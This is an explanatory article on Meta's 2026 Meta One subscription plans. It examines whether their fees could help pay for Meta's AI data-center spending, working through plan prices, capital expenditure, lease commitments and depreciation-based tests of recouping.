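# Could Meta One subscriptions pay for Meta's AI infrastructure?

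## The May 2026 launch and the question of payback

Meta One is a family of paid plans from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Some plans add features to those apps, others give creators and businesses professional tools, and two raise the limits on Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Meta announced the plans on May 27, 2026 and launched them widely in September. It had never charged consumers for the chatbot before, and nearly all of its income came from advertising.

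When Meta announced the subscriptions in May 2026, it expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion that year, mainly on data centers for AI. Bloomberg linked the subscriptions to this spending in its headline, "Meta to Sell AI Chatbot Subscriptions in Bid to Offset Spending". Whether fees of a few dollars a month could offset that much spending is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but the arithmetic is easy to get wrong, and some of the inputs have to be estimated.

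### What Meta said and what Bloomberg inferred

Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, announced the subscriptions in an Instagram post. Paid versions of Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, at $3 to $4 a month, began rolling out worldwide immediately. Meta planned to start testing the chatbot plans, at $7.99 and $19.99, the following month in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp*. MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business* reported that tests of the business and creator plans were to begin a week after the announcement in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh. Meta AI would stay free for everyday use, but heavy users would eventually reach a cap.

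The "first time" in the news coverage applies only to the chatbot. Meta already sold a subscription called Meta Verified, which confirms an account holder's identity and protects against impersonators. Perez (2026) noted in *Meta launches Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp subscriptions, with more to come* that Meta had also been testing paid features for its apps since the spring.

Bloomberg's report, which ran in Malaysia as The Star's *Meta to sell AI chatbot subscriptions to offset spending* (2026), called the two chatbot plans a key step toward a business that would "help offset" hundreds of billions of dollars of AI investment. That assessment was Bloomberg's own. The report drew on a company spokesperson, who described the plans, and on an interview with Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions. Meta declined to give the plans' usage limits. Ma discussed prices, bundles and expansion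 to more countries, and hoped that Meta would later sell access to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Neither the remarks Bloomberg attributed to Ma nor Gleit's statement, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Begins Rollout of Subscription Plans for Apps and AI*, concerns recovering the cost of data centers. Gleit described Meta as "still testing and learning".

Meta did not promise in May that subscriptions would pay for its infrastructure. Bloomberg did not quite claim it either, since a business can help offset a cost while covering only a small part of it. The inference was still reasonable, because investors had been pressing Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to show that the AI spending would produce revenue. When Meta raised its spending forecast in April, its shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion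 data centre in Louisiana*. Arab News' *Meta launches paid subscriptions for Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp* (2026) also linked the launch to investors' scrutiny of the spending. In June, *Subscriptions Are Key to Meta’s AI Transformation* (Miley, 2026) went further and put subscriptions at the center of Zuckerberg's plans for AI assistants.

Meta's shares rose more than 3% on the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* took this as a sign that Wall Street thought paid AI products could offset at least some of the cost. But Meta also held its shareholder meeting that day, where Zuckerberg said a cloud computing business was "definitely on the table", according to Sherwood News' *Meta looks to enterprise cloud subscriptions to justify ballooning capex bill*. Either piece of news could have pleased investors, so one day's trading is weak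 evidence of what they thought about paid AI products.

The Next Web also estimated that Meta would take in about $4.8 billion a year if 5% of Meta AI's roughly one billion monthly users paid $7.99 a month. But the publication called such percentages speculative and suspected that people might be reluctant to pay for something they associate with free apps.

### Why a company with free products would start charging

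Meta gives its apps away and sells advertisers access to the people who use them. *Meta Reports First Quarter 2026 Results* (Meta, 2026) puts revenue for the three months to March at $56.3 billion, including $55.0 billion, or 98%, from advertising. All other revenue, including sales of headsets and smart glasses, came to $1.29 billion. Advertising's share had hardly changed by the third quarter, when it brought in $63.06 billion of $64.60 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

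Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown times the average price per ad. In the first quarter, Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, which together account for the 33% rise in advertising revenue (1.19 × 1.12 ≈ 1.33). AI can raise both. Better recommendations keep people scrolling, which makes room for more ads, and better targeting makes each ad worth more to the advertiser. Meta has long argued that its AI investments already pay off in this way. The infrastructure that subscriptions would have to pay for also serves a business with more than $200 billion a year in sales.

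Why bother with subscriptions, then? One reason is that Meta is running out of people to add. About 3.56 billion people used its apps on an average day in March 2026, only 4% more than a year before. Perez described the apps as having reached global saturation, which leaves Meta to earn more from the audience it has. Spread over those 3.56 billion people, the first quarter's advertising works out at about $15 each, or roughly $5 a month. A user who takes the $7.99 plan therefore pays Meta more in a month than advertisers pay to reach the average user, at least before costs. (The $5 is a world average, and users in rich countries are worth a good deal more.)

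Cost is another reason for Meta to charge for AI features. Showing someone one more post costs very little, but a chatbot has to compute every answer afresh, and generating a video takes far more computing than generating a line of text. The paid plans offer more of these expensive features, such as extended reasoning and image and video generation, which Fox Business' *Meta rolls out paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* described as "more compute-intensive". A cap on free use limits how much Meta spends on its heaviest free users, and a fee recovers some of the cost of serving those who want more.

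Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were already selling chatbot subscriptions at similar prices. The Next Web's *Meta sells AI subscriptions* pointed out that OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were moving into advertising just as Meta moved into subscriptions. Companies that depended on either source of income seem to have considered it insufficient.

### The financial terms

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, such as data centers and servers. Meta also counts principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta paid $19.0 billion for property and equipment and $0.8 billion in lease principal, for a total of $19.8 billion.

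None of that $19.8 billion counts as an expense on the day Meta pays it. Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years of its use. For example, a server that costs $50,000 and lasts five years adds $10,000 to expenses in each of those years. Meta's depreciation and amortization (the same treatment for assets such as patents) came to $6.0 billion in the quarter, less than a third of its capital expenditure. Most of the cost of the current building program will therefore reduce Meta's profits in later years. Profit alone understates what Meta is paying out now, while capital expenditure alone overstates the cost of the quarter's operations because it immediately counts the full cost of buildings that may last for decades.

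Free cash flow, as Meta defines it, is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. In the first quarter, that was $32.2 billion minus $19.8 billion, or $12.4 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that free cash flow had fallen to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, when capital expenditure was $34.9 billion. Meta also raised the low end of its forecast for the year's capital expenditure, making the range $135 billion to $145 billion. In its release for that quarter, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as saying "Our investments are paying off", but he did not tie that remark to subscriptions.

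An annual rate is a month's or a quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Meta earned $1.29 billion outside advertising in the first quarter, an annual rate of about $5.1 billion. Analysts use annual rates because a new product has no full year to report, but a rate is accurate only if the period was typical. It will be too low for a product that is growing fast and too high for one that people try for a month and then cancel.

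Inference cost is the cost of the computing needed to answer users' requests, not to train the model beforehand. If generating a short video hypothetically cost Meta ten cents, a subscriber who made 40 videos a month would use up $4 of a $7.99 fee. This cost distinguishes chatbot subscriptions from most other digital subscriptions, because a chatbot's heaviest users may cost more than the fee. A newspaper spends almost nothing extra on a subscriber who reads a lot.

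### Why the headline figures do not divide

In its coverage of the new plans, Bloomberg cited Zuckerberg's pledge to spend at least $600 billion on AI infrastructure, the cost of at least $200 billion for a data center in Louisiana, and the $1.29 billion of quarterly non-advertising revenue. At that rate, Meta would take about 116 years to earn $600 billion from non-advertising revenue.

That answer means very little because the $600 billion covers several years and includes more than AI infrastructure. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* (Smith, 2025) reports that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, called it "the total envelope" of the company's US investment plans through 2028, including business operations. When Meta repeated the pledge that November, it spoke of infrastructure and jobs, according to ARY News' *Meta plans $600 billion US spend as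 AI data centers expand* (2025).

The $200 billion is an estimate for a single site, which outside investors are helping to finance. Meta did not announce this figure. In *Meta*, an article about the Louisiana project, Chowdhry traced it to an earlier Bloomberg feature that cited a person familiar with the matter. Meta has publicly committed "more than $50 billion", according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Because the site is in the United States, the $600 billion presumably includes some of its cost, so adding the two figures would count that part twice.

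The $1.29 billion differs from both because it covers three months and is revenue, before the costs of making headsets and running servers. The quarter also ended on March 31, eight weeks before Gleit's announcement, so the figure includes no income from the chatbot plans. It shows how small Meta's business outside advertising was when the plans launched, but it is useless for forecasting what they might earn.

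### How to judge the idea

A fair comparison uses annual figures. The first is how much Meta's infrastructure has to earn back each year, which depends on what Meta is spending and how long the assets last. The second is current subscription revenue, which has to be separated from the revenue of other products reported on the same line of Meta's accounts.

Current revenue says little about a product that is only months old, so the next steps build up an estimate from its parts. The first part is the value of a subscriber, and here the monthly price misleads, because sales tax, discounts, app-store commission and inference cost all come out of it. What remains after a year of those deductions is the contribution per subscriber, and only this money can go toward data centers that Meta has already built. The other part is the number of subscribers, which depends on the paying share, the percentage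 of users who pay. Meta has little history of its own to go on, so the best evidence comes from comparable services. The total is then a multiplication:

yearly contribution = users × paying share × contribution per subscriber

If a subscriber contributed $50 a year, for instance, every $1 billion of yearly infrastructure cost would take 20 million subscribers to cover.

Meta also expects other income from the same data centers, mainly from advertising and perhaps from selling computing power to other companies. Subscriptions would need to become one of the largest consumer businesses in the world to cover the whole yearly cost on their own. If advertising covers most of it, they need only earn more than the cost of the computing their subscribers use.

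## What the plans offer and what they cost

A Meta One subscriber may be paying for AI videos, WhatsApp stickers or human support at Facebook. Only some subscription revenue is therefore AI revenue, and any estimate of the AI share depends on which plans people buy. Between the announcement in May and the launch in September, Meta renamed one plan, added two and changed what others include.

### The plans announced in May

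The cheapest plans each covered one app and added features that need little AI computing. Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus cost $3.99 a month each, and WhatsApp Plus cost $2.99. Subscribers on Instagram and Facebook got detailed statistics about who viewed their Stories (posts that normally disappear after 24 hours) and could keep a Story up for longer, Tolomia reported. WhatsApp Plus offered themes, ringtones and stickers, and let people pin more chats.

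The two chatbot plans were Meta One Plus at $7.99 and Meta One Premium at $19.99. Both offered image and video generation and extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Premium had higher limits. According to CCStartup, both plans also included the features of all three app plans, so even the original "AI subscriptions" were bundles.

Meta announced an Essential plan at $14.99 and an Advanced plan at $49.99 for creators and businesses. iAfrica reported that Essential includes a verified badge, protection against impersonators and a better page of links. Advanced adds ways to reach more people, such as a higher place in search results.

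### What changed by September

Meta launched the full range on September 15, with more than 50 features. Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) gave starting prices of $2.99 for a single app, $7.99 for individual bundles and $14.99 for creator and business bundles. Meta kept all the May prices but changed the name of Meta One Plus to Meta One Core, which distinguishes the bundle from the three app plans called Plus. EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* shows that the new name was already in use while the plan had limited availability.

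Two new professional plans, Expert and Max, raised the top of the price range. Bell's *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (2026) put the range at $2.99 to $499 a month. Some customers may pay more, because BIZNEWS365's *メタ、新サブスク「Meta One」開始 Instagram・WhatsApp横断でAI機能を拡張* (2026) listed $499 as the starting price for Max.

The table gives US dollar prices at the September launch. It also includes Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which Meta sells separately.

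| Plan | Monthly price | Main contents | Where and when (2026) | What the fee buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | Themes, icons, stickers, more pinned chats, scheduled backups | Worldwide rollout from May 27 | App features |
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | Custom fonts, Story viewer information, message previews | Worldwide rollout from May 27 | App features |
| Facebook Plus | $3.99 | Custom icons, video analytics, "super reactions" | Worldwide rollout from May 27 | App features |
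| Meta One Core (Plus in May) | $7.99 | All three app plans, more AI use | Tests planned for June in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia; worldwide rollout from September 15 | Both |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | Everything in Core, a larger AI allowance | Same as Core | Both, mostly AI |
| Meta One Essential | From $14.99 | Verified badge, impersonation protection, app plans, more AI use, 3 TB of storage | Tests planned in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh; worldwide rollout from September 15 | Both |
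| Meta One Advanced | From $49.99 | Essential plus greater visibility, analytics, monthly human support, 6 TB | Same as Essential | Both |
| Meta One Expert | From $149 | Advanced plus more AI use, support five times a month, 15 TB | Worldwide rollout from September 15 | Both |
| Meta One Max | From $499 | Expert plus the largest AI allowance, unlimited support, 30 TB | Worldwide rollout from September 15 | Both |
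| Muse, free tier | $0 | The agent, up to a weekly limit | United States from September 8 | – |
| Muse Power | $20 | More use of the agent | United States from September 8 | AI capacity |
| Muse Maximum | $100 | The most use of the agent | United States from September 8 | AI capacity |

One Max subscription brings in as much money as 167 WhatsApp Plus subscriptions. Without a breakdown by plan, Meta's count of 15 million subscriptions and trials at launch is therefore little help in estimating revenue.

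The professional plans seem to have changed most. Essential still starts at $14.99, but Meta now lists AI use, cloud storage and the three app plans among its benefits, none of which appeared in iAfrica's short description in May. Meta now emphasizes reasoning less. It describes the AI part of Premium mainly as image and video generation, although an older help page on AI usage also lists more of the chatbot's "Thinking mode".

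*Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in July that Premium would start giving owners of Meta's AI glasses premium device support and more use of a feature that amplifies the voice of the person they are talking to.

### How much of each fee is for AI

The app plans include no AI allowance, and Muse's paid tiers offer almost nothing else. The bundles, starting with Core, are harder to classify because they combine the two. The three app plans cost $10.97 separately, while Core includes all of them and adds AI for $7.99. Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus together cost $7.98, so someone who wants both can get WhatsApp Plus and a larger AI allowance for one more cent.

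Almost none of that subscriber's $7.99 pays for AI, while all of it does for someone who subscribes only to generate videos. Meta receives the same fee from both, so there is no single correct figure for Core's AI revenue. Multiplying the number of Core subscribers by $7.99 gives the highest estimate.

Premium's price is easier to divide between AI and app features. Premium costs $12 more than Core, and apart from the extras for glasses, the additional money pays for AI capacity. Even if Core's whole price counts as payment for app features, about 60% of a Premium fee is AI revenue.

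The professional plans combine more AI use with other benefits. Creators get more image and video generation, and businesses get more replies from Meta Business Agent, a program that answers customers' messages. Moving from Expert to Max, at $350 a month, also raises the number of people who can share an Instagram account from 8 to 30, quadruples WhatsApp broadcast credits to 5,000 and adds a call with a content adviser every six months. A company might buy Max for any of these benefits.

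Some of what Advanced sells is closer to advertising than to AI. Meta gives subscribers a chance to appear in Facebook's feed and makes their profiles easier to find in search. According to BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money*, it was unclear whether Meta would reduce the reach of creators and businesses that do not pay. If it did, part of the income would come from people paying to keep an audience they already had.

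Small businesses cannot subscribe to Core, because Meta restricts it to adults with personal accounts and excludes Facebook Pages and Instagram business accounts. The cheapest bundle available to them is Essential, which costs almost twice as much.

Prices in India suggest that Meta discounts AI less readily than app features. The New Indian Express' *Meta introduces ‘Meta One’ unified subscription model across apps* (2026) listed app plans from ₹79 a month, Core at ₹549, Premium at ₹1,950, Essential at ₹639, Advanced at ₹2,099 and Max, the most expensive plan, at ₹20,990. Dividing each by its US price gives about 98 rupees to the dollar for Premium, 69 for Core, 42 for Essential, Advanced and Max, and 26 for the cheapest app plan. Relative to US prices, Core is therefore about 30% cheaper in India than Premium, and the cheapest app plan is 73% cheaper.

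One explanation is that an extra sticker pack costs Meta nothing to supply, while generating a video takes the same computing wherever the customer lives. This can't be the full explanation, since the professional plans also include AI and their Indian prices are low. Multiplying the worldwide number of subscribers by US prices would therefore overstate revenue.

### Muse has its own subscriptions

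Muse does tasks such as booking travel and shopping through a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported a free tier and two paid tiers, at $20 and $100 a month. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* called the paid tiers Power and Maximum. Meta announced Muse a week before it launched Meta One, and initially offered it only in the United States.

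Neither paid tier is part of Meta One. Meta does not list the Muse agent as a benefit of any of the six Meta One bundles, which range from Core to Max. Premium and Muse Power cost almost the same, and subscribing to both costs $39.99 a month.

The names make the model and the agent easy to confuse. Qureshi (2026), in *‘Meta One’ Subscriptions Launched for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp*, wrote that the "Muse generation model" powers Core's image and video tools. Paying for more images from that model does not raise a subscriber's limit on the agent. This separation may not last, because Gleit said in May that Meta wanted to bring all its subscriptions under Meta One over time.

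Counting Muse revenue as part of Meta One's would still be a mistake for now. It belongs in a wider total of Meta's AI subscriptions, where Muse's $100 tier could matter even with few customers.

### What stays free, and when people have to pay

Ordinary use of Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp remains free, as does basic use of Meta AI. Free AI use has a daily limit, according to Meta's help page, and people who reach it can upgrade or wait until it refreshes.

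Someone who generates an occasional picture may never notice the free service's limit, but a person who makes videos every evening could reach it each time. Meta can then offer a subscription just when that person wants another video, so the free service also serves as a trial of the paid one. Meta can affect the number of subscribers by changing the limit, though a stricter one might send people to a competitor's free chatbot instead.

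Paid use is also capped by a monthly allowance, which covers all of a subscriber's linked profiles and does not roll over. Subscribers who use it up have to wait for the next billing cycle unless they can move to a bigger plan. This protects Meta from having to provide unlimited video generation for $7.99. Meta's help pages describe the allowances as "more" or "expanded" without giving quantities, so neither customers nor investors can work out the price of a single video.

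New subscribers may also get a promotional period. When it ends, Meta automatically renews the subscription at the full monthly fee, unless the customer cancels first or the law forbids it. A count of subscriptions and trials can therefore include people who have not paid the full price.

Muse has a far more explicit free allowance of 100 million tokens a week, which Zuckerberg set in a launch post quoted by Samiadjie (2026) in *Meta Muse pricing*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, often parts of words. Samiadjie, whose company sells AI agents to businesses, estimated that one task might use from tens of thousands to a few million tokens. At two million tokens per task, the free tier would cover 50 tasks a week.

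Meta evidently does not expect most people who like Muse to pay for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions from the heaviest users would help cover computing costs.

### Meta Verified and the ad-free plans

Essential and Meta Verified, the company's older subscription, both offer a verified badge and protection against impersonators, while Core and Premium include neither. Meta said in May that Meta Verified would remain on sale alongside the new plans for now. If its customers later move to Essential, they will add to Meta One's subscriber count but bring in less new revenue than other subscribers, because they already pay for Meta Verified.

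Judging by Meta's own descriptions, no Meta One plan removes ads. *Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience* (Miller, 2026) said in May that subscribers could use Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp without ads. But Meta lists each plan's benefits in detail, down to the number of links a business may add to its posts, and ad removal is not among them. Meta would be unlikely to leave out the benefit that many people would value most.

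Miller may have been thinking of a different Meta subscription, which does remove ads from Facebook and Instagram. Meta introduced it in the European Union to comply with privacy rules and lowered the price in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025) announced a British version at £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 on phones for the first account. Subscribers still see posts from businesses, but Instagram promises not to use their information for ads while they pay.

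Meta's ad-free subscription in Britain is priced similarly to WhatsApp Plus and Instagram Plus, but its fee first has to replace the advertising revenue Meta loses when a customer stops seeing ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta One subscribers still see ads, so Meta earns their fees on top of its advertising revenue.

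## How much Meta is spending and what must be recovered each year

Meta does not publish a yearly cost for its AI infrastructure, so we have to estimate it from other figures. The two most quoted, $600 billion and $200 billion, are the least useful for this. Capital expenditure is a better starting point because Meta reports it every quarter, but it leaves out a growing amount of rented computing. The equipment Meta is buying in 2026 will cost it roughly $25 billion a year for five and a half years. That excludes power, staff, the cost of capital, and any equipment Meta bought earlier, rents, or buys later.

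### The $600 billion pledge

Zuckerberg first gave the $600 billion figure at a White House dinner on September 4, 2025, when President Trump asked how much Meta was going to invest. He said it would probably be at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone later picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. Meta stood by the improvised figure afterwards.

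Meta's $600 billion pledge includes ordinary business operations, as chief financial officer Li explained, so it is much less demanding than it sounds. Meta (2026) reported $72.2 billion of capital expenditure and $117.7 billion of costs and expenses for 2025. Without depreciation and amortization, which would count earlier purchases again, the two total about $171 billion, including $20 billion of share-based pay. At that pace, Meta would spend $600 billion worldwide in three and a half years.

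Meta's $600 billion pledge includes salaries and excludes data centers abroad, while its capital expenditure does the reverse. The two are therefore not directly comparable, even though the pledge averages $150 billion a year from 2025 to 2028, which is close to Meta's capital expenditure for 2026. Without knowing when Meta started counting or how much of its spending is in the United States, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $600 billion will go to data centers.

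### Hyperion, from $10 billion to $200 billion

In December 2024, Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It later named the site Hyperion and enlarged the plans. In October 2025, Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, and the partners estimated that the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment would cost $27 billion. Meta's public commitment has since grown to more than $50 billion, while Bloomberg's unconfirmed estimate is at least $200 billion.

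The rise from $10 billion to $200 billion reflects a larger site and prices that cover different things, so it isn't a twentyfold cost overrun. The $27 billion pays for a campus without servers, which usually account for most of the cost of an AI data center. The $200 billion presumably includes servers, and if it covers enough years, it may also include replacing them. Bloomberg's figure came without a schedule, so it can't be turned into a yearly cost.

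Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and each pays its share of the construction. Meta will rent the finished buildings on leases with an initial four-year term that it can extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may owe the venture a capped payment based on the campus's value at the time. Blue Owl's funds expect to recover their share of the construction spending from Meta's rent.

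When the partners formed the venture, they also agreed on a one-time payment to Meta. That payment is probably the $2.55 billion of proceeds from a "Venture distribution" in Meta's accounts for the last quarter of 2025. Meta recorded it separately from capital expenditure, so the $72.2 billion for 2025 doesn't subtract any money received from partners.

### Capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026

Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025, 84% more than the $39.2 billion it spent in 2024. Spending rose again in 2026 after a low first quarter, which S&P Global (2026) correctly attributed mainly to the timing of purchases. Meta (2026) reported $31.1 billion for the second quarter, and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gave $34.9 billion for the third.

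| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | $43.6 billion |
| First quarter 2026 | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | $96.9 billion | $85.8 billion | $11.1 billion |

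In January, Meta forecast that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. It raised the forecast to $125 billion to $145 billion in April, then raised only the low end, to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the last three months to meet the forecast. Even the lower amount would be 41% more than it spent in the third quarter. Some of that spending may be delayed until 2027, as some purchases seem to have been delayed past the first quarter, but analysts were expecting about $140 billion for the year, according to Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha, whom Gerut quoted.

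Meta's forecast does not extend past 2026. The only figure for 2027 is Otto's for the whole industry, whose spending on technology infrastructure she expected to rise from $790 billion to $1.2 trillion. If Meta kept its share, its capital expenditure would be about $213 billion. Meta could easily spend more or less than this extrapolation, but it is a reason not to treat $140 billion as the peak.

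### What capital expenditure leaves out

Meta can get computing power without buying servers. It can pay a cloud company and record the bill as an ordinary expense, or rent a data center under an operating lease and record the rent as an expense over the lease term. Neither payment counts as capital expenditure, unlike the principal on a finance lease. In a joint venture, such as those with Blue Owl and the asset manager BlackRock, the partner puts up part of the capital and Meta pays its share later as rent.

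Meta's leases and contracts commit it to far more spending than its capital expenditure suggests. At the end of March 2026, Meta (2026) disclosed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers, and $237.7 billion of contracts that it could not cancel. BTW Media put the leases at $279.0 billion by the end of June, and Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* put the contracts at $349.3 billion on the same date. The September figures come from *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

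| Commitments at the end of | Leases not yet started | Non-cancelable contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion | $420.6 billion |
| June 2026 | $279.0 billion | $349.3 billion | $628.3 billion |
| September 2026 | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | $810.2 billion |

The total almost doubled in six months. Meta has also agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, though it will owe less if the provider finds other customers for that capacity. Adding that amount brings the total to the $825 billion reported in October's headlines.

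Like the $600 billion, this is a total for many years. Some leases won't start until 2036, and some run for 30 years. In July, for example, Meta signed data center leases worth about $68 billion, with terms of 18 to 20 years. Spread evenly over those terms, the cost is between $3.4 billion and $3.8 billion a year, beginning when the leases start in 2027 and 2028. The contracts fall due sooner. Of the $349.3 billion outstanding in June, Meta had to pay $53.5 billion by the end of 2026 and $81.7 billion in 2027.

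Not all of the spending under these contracts is for AI. The contracts include energy, which data centers need whether or not they run AI, and headsets and glasses for Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division. Meta does not say how much each accounts for.

### How to avoid counting a dollar twice

Suppose Meta orders $1 billion of servers for delivery next year. The order adds $1 billion to its contractual commitments today. When Meta pays, the same $1 billion becomes capital expenditure, and over the following years it becomes depreciation. Adding commitments, capital expenditure and depreciation together would therefore count the servers three times.

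It would be a similar mistake to add the $27 billion construction budget for Hyperion, a joint venture, to the rent on the finished buildings. The two are largely the same money, because the investors who pay for the buildings expect the rent to repay them. Meta's own spending on a project can also move between categories. In 2025 it paid $2.4 billion for assets held for sale, which it did not include in capital expenditure. These were probably data centers that Meta planned to transfer to a partner, in which case it will pay for them again through rent.

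The safest method is to count each cost in the year Meta uses what it paid for. A year's cost is then depreciation on the buildings and equipment Meta owns, rent on the data centers it leases, its cloud bills, and the running costs of its own sites. This method excludes future commitments until the service begins, and it excludes capital expenditure entirely because depreciation already accounts for it.

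Meta's published accounts include depreciation but combine cloud bills and data center running costs with other expenses. On the October 2026 earnings call, Li named cloud purchases, depreciation and data center operations as the causes of rising infrastructure costs, and separately listed AI tokens bought from other companies, according to a translation in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). The translation gives no amount for any of them. An outsider can therefore calculate the cost of what Meta owns fairly well but has to guess the rest.

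### From $140 billion to a yearly cost

The annual cost of a purchase depends on both its price and the number of years over which Meta spreads it. In January 2025 Meta extended the estimated useful life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which it expected to lower that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. It spreads the cost of buildings over 25 to 30 years.

If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, near the middle of its forecast, and all of it goes on equipment that lasts 5.5 years, the yearly cost is

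$140 billion ÷ 5.5 ≈ $25.5 billion.

This is a simplification, because some of the money pays for buildings. If 30% of it did, and the buildings lasted 25 years, the yearly cost would fall to about $19.5 billion. But whatever lifespan Meta uses in its accounts, rivals' newer chips may make its servers too expensive to run long before they stop working. If all $140 billion went on equipment that was worth replacing after three years, the yearly cost would be almost $47 billion.

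A bigger problem is that the $25.5 billion covers only one year's purchases. Meta will buy more in 2027, while it is still depreciating what it bought in 2026. If it spent $140 billion every year on equipment that lasted 5.5 years, depreciation would reach about $51 billion in the second full year and $76 billion in the third, and would eventually level off at $140 billion a year, the same as its annual spending.

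Meta's depreciation is still near the start of that increase. Company-wide depreciation and amortization was $18.6 billion in 2025 and $6.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $25 billion. Most of that was for things Meta bought before 2026, so it is not the same $25 billion as in the example. Adding a full year's depreciation on the 2026 purchases to the 2025 total gives about $44 billion. This estimate is rough because it includes depreciation that will end on some old servers, and less than a full year's depreciation on much of what Meta bought in 2025. But it is a better guide than the current rate to the expense Meta will soon have to record.

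Meta must also cover running costs, including electricity, staff, repairs and cooling. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $526 million at a hypothetical six cents each. Electricity for several such sites would cost a few billion dollars a year. Total running costs are probably still smaller than the depreciation on the servers.

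### Three tests of "recouping"

Recouping Meta's AI spending could mean any of three things. The table applies each meaning to the same $140 billion, assuming a 5.5-year life.

| Test | Yearly amount | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match the year's capital expenditure | $140 billion | Can this income pay for construction as it happens? |
| Cover yearly depreciation and running costs | About $25 billion, plus running costs | Does the infrastructure pay its way once it is in use? |
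| Earn a return on the investment | About $34 billion, plus running costs | Was this a good use of shareholders' money? |

Comparing income with capital expenditure each year is useful for judging whether Meta needs to borrow or sell shares. But it understates AI's profitability in years of heavy building and overstates it afterwards. Meta could pass this test immediately by stopping construction, even if its existing data centers were earning nothing.

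In accounting terms, subscriptions pay for the infrastructure if they cover its annual depreciation and running costs. This definition suits most discussions of subscriptions because it compares a year of fees with the cost of using the equipment for a year. It also allows a partial answer, since a contribution of $2.5 billion would offset about a tenth of a $25.5 billion cost. If each subscriber contributed $50 a year, covering the full cost would take about 510 million subscribers.

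A company that only covers its depreciation has got its money back and nothing more, years after spending it. Investors could have earned something elsewhere in the meantime. To include what they gave up, one can treat the purchase like a loan with equal yearly payments:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the return investors require and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. With a cost of $140 billion, a required return of 10% and a life of 5.5 years, the payment is about $34 billion a year. Over 5.5 years that adds up to $189 billion, or $49 billion more than Meta paid. The 10% is an assumption, and the calculation ignores tax. At 8%, the payment is still about $32 billion a year.

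Under this test, if the equipment sat idle for a year before it earned anything, the required payment would rise from $34 billion to nearly $38 billion. In practice, the equipment would also be a year older. A product that takes several years to find paying customers therefore has to earn more when it does, which is a disadvantage for subscriptions that Meta has only just begun to sell.

The tests don't determine which of Meta's businesses should cover the cost. Meta also uses the same servers to choose Instagram posts and match ads to users, so charging the full amount to subscriptions would overstate their share, though it does show the total to be divided among the businesses.

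### How Meta pays in the meantime

Meta's existing business generated a steady $31.9 billion to $32.8 billion in operating cash flow in each of the first three quarters of 2026. Free cash flow still turned negative because capital expenditure rose by $15 billion between the first quarter and the third. By the second quarter, free cash flow was already 91% lower than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

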